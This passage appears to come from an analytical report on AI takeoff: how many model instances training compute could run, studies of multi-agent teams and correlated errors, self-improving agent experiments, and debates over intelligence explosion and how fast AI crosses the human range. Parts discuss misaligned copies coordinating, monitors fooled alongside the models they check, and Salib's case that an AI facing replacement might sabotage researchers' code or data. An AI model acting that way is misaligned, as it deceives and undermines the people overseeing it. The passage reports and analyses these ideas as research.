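Developers can avoid damaging a general model by training a copy as a specialist. Genewein and colleagues imagine giving one instance many lifetimes of simulated practice and then running as many copies as needed. A fleet of different specialists would together have every skill, although no single instance would. Whether "the AI" has a broader range of skills than any person then depends on whether the term refers to the fleet or to one instance.

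An AI at human level in every field would have to learn on the job, because people do. That could make it harder for copies of the AI to share what they learn. If each copy changed its own weights as it worked, the copies would soon differ, and the averaging that Hinton describes depends on their being the same.

### How many copies the same compute could run

Training a large model takes far more calculation than running one instance of it, so a developer that has just finished training has enough computers for a great many instances. A rough formula is

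instance-years = *C* ÷ (2 × *P* × *s* × *T*),

where *C* is the compute used in training, *P* the number of weights the model uses for each token, *s* the number of tokens an instance writes per second and *T* the number of seconds in a year. The 2 is there because each weight requires about one multiplication and one addition.

A model that uses 10¹¹ weights per token needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write each token. At 10 tokens a second, an instance needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP a second, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a year. If training such a model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same amount of compute could run it for 7.9 million instance-years. If training took three months, the same computers could run about 32 million instances at once for another three months. An instance can run for all 8,760 hours of a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so 7.9 million instance-years contain about as many hours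 as 35 million years of full-time employment.

The writer Holden Karnofsky relies on estimates like this to argue that AI systems no cleverer than people could be dangerous simply because there were so many of them. The estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Ten tokens a second is faster than anyone talks, but nobody knows how many tokens of written reasoning correspond to a minute of human thought. If the model has to write ten times as much as the example allows to do a person's work, the total falls to 0.8 million.

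Memory matters even more. Each running instance of a model keeps its own record of every token in its context. Suppose, in round numbers, that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, has 80 gigabytes of memory and costs $2 an hour to rent. If computing speed were the only limit, it could run 200 instances of the model in the example, at $88 each per year. But if the record takes a third of a megabyte per token, which is plausible for a model of this size, a context of 100,000 tokens fills 33 gigabytes. After storing its share of the weights, the chip has room for about two such instances. The cost then rises to nearly $9,000 a year for each instance, and the 8 million instance-years shrink to about 80,000. Developers can compress the records or move them to cheaper storage, so the true figure for long tasks probably lies between these extremes.

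Newer training runs raise the estimate. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Two more years at that rate would increase 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 8 × 10²⁷, enough to run the same model for 126 million instance-years. The newer model would probably be larger, though. If it used four times as many weights per token, the figure would be 32 million.

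Genewein and colleagues also estimate, conservatively in their view, that better chips and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. A task that cost $1 billion would cost about a quarter of a million dollars after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. Prices for a given benchmark score have fallen faster since 2023, by a factor of five to thirteen a year in the studies they cite, partly because suppliers compete. If spending on hardware also kept growing as it has, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade. Each instance that could run today could then become ten billion instances, more than the number of people alive. They caution that spending may slow, more capable models may need much more compute, and developers may use much of the compute for research.

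These reductions apply to abilities that already exist, and the first system at human level in every field may need an enormous amount of compute to run. If each instance needed a million times as much as in the example, the same total compute would run eight of them for a year. If the requirement fell fourfold each year, that compute would run about 8,000 five years later. Without any change in its skills, the system would have gone from being comparable to a handful of misaligned employees to being comparable to a large company.

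### Whether a team of copies outperforms one

Eight thousand instances match a well-run company of 8,000 people only if they work together as well as people do. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. But they think human organisations get their abilities from diversity and specialisation as well as from doing many things at once, and they consider it an open question how far copies of one language model can achieve the same.

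The most careful comparison so far is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT. They compared a single agent, meaning a model that works in steps, uses tools and reacts to the results, with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents had no contact and a program joined their outputs. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work, decentralised teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. The researchers tested 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and total compute budget.

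| Tasks | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read regulatory filings while another looks for news of a merger, and a coordinator can combine the findings. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. A single agent making a wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though the recipe took no time to find and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its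 budget on messages about a task that needed only one agent.

Coordination added 58% overhead for independent teams, 285% for centralised ones and 515% for hybrids. Independent teams also amplified errors 17-fold and centralised teams about fourfold, by a measure based on the extra work visible in the records of each run. Failure rates rose much less. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for single agents.

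Because teams and single agents had equal compute, each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone. The negative results show that dividing a fixed budget can do harm, but not that a developer with spare computers would lose by running more copies, which is the situation in the arithmetic above. The study also used only 20 tasks per configuration for software repair and typed commands, and its strongest models date from 2025. Even so, its finding that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could succeed on more than about 45% of the tasks may well hold for better models. A human-level AI would succeed alone at most ordinary jobs, so extra copies would be useful mainly for doing more jobs, and for jobs too large for one instance.

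A human team with one expert can let the expert decide, but teams of language models may not do this well. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that self-organising teams of models did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, even when the researchers told them who it was. The teams compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did so more. This also made them harder for a hostile member to mislead. Sotala hoped that digital minds might escape socially motivated thinking, but these models, which learned from human writing, deferred too much to other members.

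### Shared errors

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits what they can gain by checking each other. Statisticians have a formula for this, which Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply to teams of AI agents. If *N* agents have answers that correlate to degree *ρ*, the team is worth

*N*ₑ = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. With no correlation, thirty agents are worth thirty. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth fewer than two, and a million would still be worth no more than two, because for large teams the formula approaches 1 ÷ *ρ*.

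Bertalanič and Fortuna measured teams of one to thirty agents, using mostly small models. On 724 difficult multiple-choice questions, copies of a model agreed almost completely before any discussion, and thirty that debated produced hardly more variety of answers than one. On about a thousand arithmetic problems, thirty copies that did not see each other's answers wrote about as varied a set of responses as six independent agents would. When they debated, that number fell to 1.8. Much of the lost variety consisted of different wrong numbers, so losing it did little harm. But by a measure that counts only whether answers are right, teams stopped gaining from extra members with or without debate. Individual agents did improve when they reconsidered their answers, but they improved about as much from rereading their own answer as from reading those of other agents.

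Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two agents with different configurations could match or beat sixteen identical ones. Their explanation is that each agent helps the team only to the extent that it adds information the others don't. The models were again small, with seven or eight billion weights each.

Retraining the same model adds little diversity. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a 2026 paper, describes two judges trained from one base model by the same method, with only the random starting point changed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11, much less than an independent judge would have.

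Even models from different companies can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people who correlate at 0.2 are worth 2.1. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not always select the right answer because the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

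The overlap is smaller in some fields. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 everyday calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between different models' results, low enough for a mixed team to be worth trying. But it is doubtful that better models will be more diverse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. It also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

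### Work that copies do well

Correlated errors matter when many agents work on the same question and nobody can tell which answer is right, but they hardly matter when a thousand copies translate a thousand different documents. Copies also help a great deal when a program can easily check their answers, because then only one attempt has to succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts will produce at least one success 63% of the time, and five hundred will do so 99% of the time. The benefit disappears only if every copy fails for the same reason.

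*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes EinsteinArena, a platform where agents post solutions to open problems, a program verifies them, and other agents build on what worked. Agents there raised the lower bound for the kissing number in eleven dimensions from 593 to 604. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch another of the same size without overlapping. This is a real mathematical discovery by a group, but the new bound alone doesn't show whether one agent with the same compute would have reached it.

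Progress is less smooth when results are harder to check. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes ten thousand agents whose only instruction was to improve the initial training of language models. Some act as principal investigators, who compete for compute by writing grant proposals that other agents review. A human "mayor" allocates resources but assigns no tasks. One simulated laboratory reported a way to reach the same quality with about 30% less compute. The laboratories that tested this claim do not yet agree about it. Ten thousand agents can produce claims very quickly, but they still have to find out which are true, and agents with the same blind spots are poor at checking each other's work.

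Developers are also trying to train agents to cooperate. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a simulated research community built to generate training data for this. Its agents choose from about 1,500 open problems and submit papers to an automated conference. The conference checks each answer, then a referee decides whether the paper derives it properly. The agents compete for credit, money and the attention of a simulated public. If such training works, the poor teamwork in the earlier experiments may have been a weakness of models trained only to work alone.

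Large groups of agents already exist. The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involved roughly 1,200 agents run by OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

Human wrongdoers are restrained by the need to find willing accomplices, but such a group may not be. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misalignment that arises during a task might appear in many instances at once, and that agents that are safe individually are often unsafe as a group. But Sotala's perfect co-operation is not guaranteed. Two copies of a chess program playing each other are opponents, because each is trying to win for its own side. Copies of a misaligned AI would work together reliably only if they all aimed for the same outcome in the world, rather than each aiming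 to complete its own assignment.

Copies of a model share its weaknesses, which could help or hinder the people overseeing them. A test that exposes one copy will probably expose the others. But if the monitors are copies of the same model, an argument that fools one will probably fool them all.

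## Self-modification and the building of successors

However many copies of a model there are, each has only the abilities of the original. For AI to become more capable than its first human-level version, something in the system has to change. There are four main kinds of change, and they make very different demands:

| Change | What it requires | Time | Nearest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
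| Rewriting instructions and tools | Permission to edit the system's own files | Minutes to edit, often days to test | Studying a better method |
| Retraining the weights | The weights, a training program and a group of chips | Hours to weeks | Training a skill by practice |
| Designing a successor | A data centre, training data and research skill | Months | Teaching a pupil who overtakes the teacher |
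| Improving the hardware | Better chips, and factories to make them | Minutes to switch chips, years to develop them | Taking a stimulant |

### What each change involves

In every AI agent, the model is surrounded by ordinary code, which engineers call scaffolding. The scaffolding holds the agent's instructions, connects the model to tools such as a file editor, and controls what stays in its context. An agent that can program can rewrite its scaffolding if it has permission to edit the files, and anyone who has kept the old version can undo the change. Several research systems already rewrite their own scaffolding.

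Retraining is harder because an instance of a model does not automatically have access to its own weights, any more than the company's customers do. It also takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token of data, three times as many as running the model, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every weight. For the model with 10¹¹ weights in the earlier example, another 10 million tokens of training would take 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is about four hours of work for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, but the job would need a group of chips because the weights would not fit in one chip's memory. Research prototypes retrain themselves in this way, but commercial models normally do not.

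Training a successor from scratch is a much larger undertaking. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 350 million chip-hours on the same kind of chip, or roughly 160,000 chips for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $700 million. A misaligned AI could hardly do this in secret, but it might influence a run that its developer was paying for, since AI systems already help write research code and plan and analyse experiments, as Genewein and colleagues note. A developer can also make a successor by training an existing model further, which costs far less, so there is no sharp boundary between retraining a system and replacing it.

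Hardware improves more slowly than code because someone has to manufacture it. The amount of compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and for much of that time computers have helped to design their own replacements. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the writer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, whose engineers use computers with the latest chips to simulate and lay out the next ones. Better chips make this work easier, but Vinding thinks this direct feedback loop has led to continued growth rather than an abrupt explosion.

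An AI can also improve later systems without touching their code. Other models can reuse the tools, proofs and notes it produces, and developers can train the next model on them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for playing chess, shogi and Go, became superhuman by training repeatedly on its own games, with no change to its design. Genewein and colleagues compare this with human culture, which has done much more than genetic change to make people more capable in recent history. They add that an AI's code can be edited much faster than human genes change, so design changes could matter far more for AI than genetic change has for us.

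### Experiments with self-improving systems

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the new version would do better. Nobody has built a practical one, because it is almost never possible to prove that a change to an AI system will help. Giving an agent another tool, for example, may make it perform worse.

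Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They began with one coding agent, made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tools for running commands and for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, their program chose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studied records of its performance, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new version then attempted coding tasks, starting with ten. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive.

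The system's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The model's weights never changed. The improvements included better editing tools, ways of managing long contexts and a review step for proposed solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two weaker versions of the system. In one, the original agent made every modification, so a better agent could not use its improved skills to build the next one. In the other, the system always worked from the latest agent and kept no archive. Both did worse than the full system. The first comparison suggests that the improvements helped produce further improvements, at least over 80 rounds.

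However, the starting agent was deliberately simple, so some of the gain may have come from rediscovering features that human engineers already build into good agents. The system also selected agents using the same benchmarks on which its results were reported, which can inflate scores. But Zhang and colleagues found that the new features also helped with other models and tasks.

They also assumed that an agent better at coding is better at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), relies less on this assumption because it scores an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. Live-SWE-Agent, also in the survey, changes its tools while working on a task instead of between rounds. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting an agent edit the procedure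 it uses to modify itself, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it with gains in more than one field. All three systems rewrite the code around a model without changing its weights.

SEAL, a "self-adapting" language model that MIT researchers built in 2025, changed its own weights. A model with 7 billion weights read a passage, wrote study notes and trained on them. The researchers then asked it questions about the passage without the text, and rewarded it for notes that led to more correct answers. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, 39.7% when it also trained on notes it had written before this reward training, and 47.0% with notes it wrote afterwards. Training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%. But as SEAL trained on one passage after another, it did worse on the earlier ones, which is the forgetting problem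 that makes learning on the job difficult.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system also from 2025, edits other programs. A language model proposes changes, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the basis for more changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method. It also made one component of the code that trains Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training overall by 1%. These figures imply that the component took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it slightly sped up the training of its own successors.

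In a similar test, Anthropic gives each Claude model code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. Developers use this skill to build new models, but Claude changes neither its own weights nor its own scaffolding during the test. Code that can be made 52 times faster must also have been very inefficient to begin with. Companies have already removed most of the obvious waste from the code for their largest training runs, which is probably why AlphaEvolve saved only 1% there. In both cases, a program can also measure success simply by timing the result, whereas people can take a long time to judge whether a new model reasons better.

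### Good's argument from machine design

These systems improved parts of AI without being better than their designers overall. The classic argument for runaway improvement starts with a machine that is. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument, with one unstated premise added as the fourth step, is this:

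1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better than any person at designing machines.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer could design a better machine.
5. The better machine could design one that was better still, and so on, producing an "intelligence explosion".

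The first step compares the machine with any one person, but the fourth depends on what people achieved together. If ten thousand people built the machine, it could be a better designer than each of them and still be unable to repeat their work alone. The fifth step assumes that the improvements do not shrink too quickly. If the first new machine gains 10 points on some scale of ability and each later gain is half the one before, every generation is better than the last, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for any such sequence of systems, including those whose gains soon dwindle.

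Good's machine is far above human level by definition, so his argument does not cover the case of a machine that only matches its designers. Such a machine would design about as well as they do. If a thousand researchers had built it, one instance running at human speed would add 0.1% to their workforce. It would have no special ability to build a better machine, so the first step of Good's argument would be false.

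Reaching human level gives no reason to expect AI progress to stop. People would already have improved less capable systems to that level, and engineers often build machines that surpass them at particular tasks, such as chess. If the human team could build the next model, a team of equally good AI researchers with the same equipment could build it too. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems no better than people at AI research would eventually speed it up, because there would be many of them and they would work fast, until something else limited progress.

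It also matters which humans the machine equals. An AI as good as the median practitioner in every field would be only an average AI researcher. It could take over much of the coding and testing, but the field would still depend on its best human researchers for the hardest ideas. An AI as good as the best researcher would not have that limitation, though it would still be well short of Good's machine, which far surpasses every human.

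### Chollet's objection

In his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet argued that superhuman AI will be the work of civilisation, which includes books, computers, mathematics and the internet as well as brains. He observed that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence greater than itself (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018), and concluded that no human could do so alone in one lifetime. In his view, each AI that civilisation builds will be no more able to design its own superior than a single human is. It will be another useful tool, and progress will continue at roughly the old pace.

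In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the assumption that one agent cannot get much further on a problem than civilisation has. People had accumulated knowledge of Go over many generations, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it after playing itself for three days. He also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online, led by four chess masters. He concluded that humans often combine their brainpower very inefficiently.

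Go is a favourable example for Yudkowsky because its rules never change and a computer can play millions of games and score each one. An AI researcher has to run expensive experiments and may not know for months whether an idea works on a large model. AlphaGo Zero was also built by a company with excellent engineers and many chips, so it shows that an AI can surpass civilisation at a task, but not that an AI could have built AlphaGo Zero.

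However, Chollet's evidence is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of the billions of people he counts lived before electronic computers, and very few of the rest tried to build an AI. Yudkowsky adds that human brains are all very similar, so we can learn little from even the greatest scientists about what a much larger or faster mind could do. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but whose computers do not. Waiting for experiments might limit their speedup to 50-fold, but that would still be an enormous change.

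An AI would not have to work alone, because copies of it could form an organisation. Yudkowsky sees little practical difference between a hundred agents and one if the hundred behave coherently from the outside. Genewein and colleagues describe automated corporations in which agents could exchange so much information that an AI chief executive could "talk" to every employee, avoiding much of the hierarchy that large human companies need. Today's teams of copies fall far short of this because they make the same errors and waste effort on coordination. They would do best at the parts of AI research where a program can score each attempt, as with Anthropic's training code.

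Even if Chollet is entirely right about individuals, claim B could still be true. If only civilisations can build greater intelligence, a civilisation with millions of AI researchers might build it much sooner than one without them. His objection is strongest against the idea that a single AI could make itself superintelligent without outside help.

### Whether a misaligned AI would want to improve itself

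An AI that could improve itself might choose not to. Most accounts of the danger assume that it would, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a sensible AI would be afraid of its successor for the same reason that people are afraid of AI: the successor would be more capable and might have different aims. (He uses words such as "fear" only as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.)

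Salib argues that an AI may have trouble copying its aims into the next version, because training often produces a system with aims different from the ones its designers rewarded. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers moved the AI to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys that it could not use.

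Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips has accidentally come to value bending metal. It retrains itself with the original reward, and the new version discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster and comes to value casting instead. The new version is better at earning the reward but disastrous for the old AI's own aims. To avoid this, the AI would have to find its real aims among billions of weights and transfer them, which human researchers do not know how to do reliably either.

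Retraining and designing a successor are the most dangerous kinds of change, since both can create new aims. Salib thinks that even exact copies could become rivals, because an AI that wants to maximise the amount of metal *it* bends would gain nothing from the metal its copy bends. He considers faster hardware a limited and fairly low-risk improvement, but thinks it might require a chip factory, which people would probably notice. Running much faster could also change what an AI wants.

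His argument is weakest for changes to scaffolding. An AI that gives itself a better file editor keeps the same weights, can test the result and can go back to the old version if something goes wrong. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores with changes of this kind. Some risk remains, because new instructions can alter how a model behaves. But a cautious AI could gain a good deal of ability this way before it had to risk retraining.

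Salib also considers the order in which an AI would acquire three abilities. He thinks that by far the most likely order is recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, then improving itself, then making sure that the successor shares its aims. Most people can understand the danger, few can improve on the best current AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that could improve itself would therefore already know the risk but not how to avoid it. Salib predicts that progress will plateau at roughly human level for a time, "at least if AIs have their way".

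Three of the other orders would lead to immediate and unlimited self-improvement. In each, the AI learns to align its successors before it learns that misalignment is dangerous. Salib doubts this is likely unless alignment happens almost by accident as systems become more capable, in which case people would have less to worry about.

Fear of a successor would restrain an AI only if it had more to lose by improving than by staying as it was. Suppose that it expects to achieve a share *s* of what it wants if it stays the same, and a share *w* through a successor with the same aims. If *p* is the probability that the successor has those aims, and a successor with different aims is worth nothing to it, then improvement is worth the risk when

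*p* × *w* > *s*.

An AI in a secure position might have *s* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.8, so it would need to be more than 50% sure of its successor. If its developers were about to replace it, *s* might be only 0.01, and with *w* = 0.5 it would need to be only more than 2% sure. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running old models when better ones arrive. He treats this as a reason for AI systems to sabotage human research, but it also gives a system facing replacement less reason to be careful in its own research.

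Salib's argument applies only to systems with lasting aims of their own. An agent that just carries out its assigned task has no reason to care what a later version will want, and will rewrite itself or design a new model if someone asks. Salib accepts that people could use such agents to improve AI, and that people could push AI beyond human level without any self-improving system. He suggests that the first few AI systems capable of improving themselves might cooperate to stop this by adding errors to researchers' code or corrupting their data. To do so, they would have to be misaligned, well coordinated and able to deceive every major laboratory. Unless they succeeded, an AI that refused to improve itself might stay near human level while other systems surpassed it.

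### What counts as the same system

Salib treats it as irrelevant whether the improved AI is "really" the same one, because the original is concerned with whether its aims survive. People who have to contain the AI, however, need to know whether the system running today is the one they tested and approved.

For ordinary software, version histories, release records and cryptographic signatures kept outside the program establish whether it is still the same program after a change. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) considers a system that can also change the tests it uses to recognise itself. He argues that any modification must leave something fixed, since otherwise no object has persisted through the change.

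Perrier expresses this in linear algebra. Let *U* be the operation that modifies the system, and Π an operation that picks out the part that makes it the same system. The modification preserves identity if

*U*Π = Π*U*,

which means that it does not mix this part with the rest. A third operation, *D*, tells the system's parts apart, and the system builds its description of itself out of *D*. Perrier proves that if *UD* and *DU* differ, the modification will generally disturb that description too, unless the effects happen to cancel out. A system that can rewrite its own *D* may have no part that stays fixed under every operation. Whether it is still the same system then depends on what an observer chooses to hold constant. The proof concerns an abstract model, and it does not establish that any real AI has this structure.

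The Darwin Gödel Machine kept the weights fixed, along with the rules for choosing parents and adding agents to the archive, so it was clear what had persisted through 80 rounds. Hyperagents makes the modification procedure itself editable, so less stays constant. People who control the computers can still keep records that the AI cannot alter, but a record shows only that version 80 descends from version 1. If the weights are unchanged, a tester can reuse earlier test results for the model and concentrate on its new tools and instructions. Retraining may also change the model's aims, so the tester would have to examine them again.

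## How long AI has taken to cross the human range in particular skills

The experiments with self-improving systems are too recent and too narrow to show how long AI would stay near human level. There is a much longer record of AI crossing the human range, from weak performers to the best, in single skills. If crossings took a few weeks, AI would be near human level only briefly, but if they took decades, societies might have time to learn how to contain systems about as capable as people.

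### Two expectations

Yudkowsky expects AI to cross the human range quickly. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, he draws much the same diagram as Bostrom, with Einstein in Witten's place. He argues that the village idiot and Einstein have brains with the same parts, and that the difference in design between them is tiny compared with the difference between either and a chimpanzee. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right.

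Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) spells out what the diagram implies for AI. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. Alexander had found this convincing partly because of Go. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who gave it an eleven-stone head start. By his account, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015, and six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

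Grace looked at the history of the same games and expected AI to cross the human range slowly. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), she points out that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Garry Kasparov. Backgammon took about two decades, and Go programs had been improving gradually for many years. Machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be crossing the human range gradually. Most of the skills in which AI had crossed it in years rather than decades were easy or narrow, such as arithmetic. AlphaGo's victory a year later does not contradict her, because those six months cover only the top of the range, from the professionals to the champion.

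### What brains can show

The similarity of human brains is weaker evidence for a quick crossing than it seems. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow car with a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car needs, so an afternoon's repair may be enough to make it fast. Somebody who builds a car from scratch and gets it to two miles an hour can't conclude from this that it will soon match the fastest. Likewise, a human mind that works poorly may be a good design with faults, such as harmful mutations, whereas an AI at the same level may lack the design altogether. Grace adds that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, yet AI did not quickly go from having no abilities, like a dead brain, to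 surpassing living people.

Her reply removes a reason to think the human range is narrow, but it doesn't show that the range is wide. AI Impacts, a research project that Grace co-founded, looks for direct evidence in *The range of human intelligence*. It cites a 1957 study that found the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. These are large differences among people who had chosen the field, but they don't measure how much engineering it would take to get a machine from one level to the other. AI Impacts concludes that human variation alone supports few predictions about the pace of AI.

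The width of the range also depends on the unit of measurement. Alexander compares encephalisation quotients, which relate brain size to body size and are about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 against 2). Alexander also considers whether the human range might be vast. Steadily improving AI would then need a long time to cross it, but evolution would have covered the same distance very quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

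Grace gives a numerical reason why general AI might cross faster than chess programs did. Chess players have Elo ratings, on which a player 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points against them. Doubling the hardware adds only 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program. She makes a very rough estimate of what doubling a brain would add:

1. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale.
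2. Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so the doubling corresponds to about two standard deviations of intelligence.
3. One standard deviation of chess skill is about 300 points. If a standard deviation of intelligence is worth half as much, the doubling adds 2 × 150 = 300 points.

A beginner and the best human player are about 2,100 points apart. At 300 points per doubling of brain size, seven doublings would cover the distance, compared with 35 to 70 doublings for a chess program. Grace calls each of the correlations behind this estimate problematic. The estimate also extrapolates from small differences between people to a doubling, which is far outside normal variation, and treats a correlation as though larger brains caused all of the difference. It shows that a method that scaled like brains could cross the human range quickly, but it is no evidence that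 AI developers have such a method.

### Measured crossing times

AI Impacts later tried to date the crossings of several skills. The choice of human at each end matters a great deal:

| Skill | Start | End | Years | Bottom of the range | Top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 | Beginner, Elo 800 | Highest human rating on record |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 | Beginner | World champion |
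| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | Beginner | Top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 | Someone who has just learned the game | One strong professional |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | 1996 | 2016 | 20 | Slightly below a specialist | A typical specialist |
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Median of five untrained people | One trained person |

Chess has the best data, although the starting date comes from a graph whose sources nobody has traced. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the end of the crossing at 2006, when the program Rybka had a rating of 2902, higher than any human's before or since. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, but one match does not establish a higher rating. Using 1997 instead would shorten the crossing from 49 years to 40.

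From 1957 to 2006, the best chess program gained about 43 rating points a year. From 2006 to July 2020, it went from 2902 to 3558, or about 47 points a year. Programs therefore kept improving at nearly the same rate as they passed the top of the human range. By 2020, the rating gap implied that the best human ever would score about 2% against the best program, though this comparison is approximate because humans and programs have mostly earned their ratings against different opponents. At 43 points a year, a program would need about 33 years to go from beginner to professional level, around 2200, and another 16 to pass the best human.

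The other dates are less certain. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, bases the start date on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki. The end date is firmer, because AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and a version released that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts with Arthur Samuel's program, which played on television in 1956, and ends with Chinook, which became world champion in 1994. Chinook won the title without beating the previous champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew with pancreatic cancer after six drawn games.

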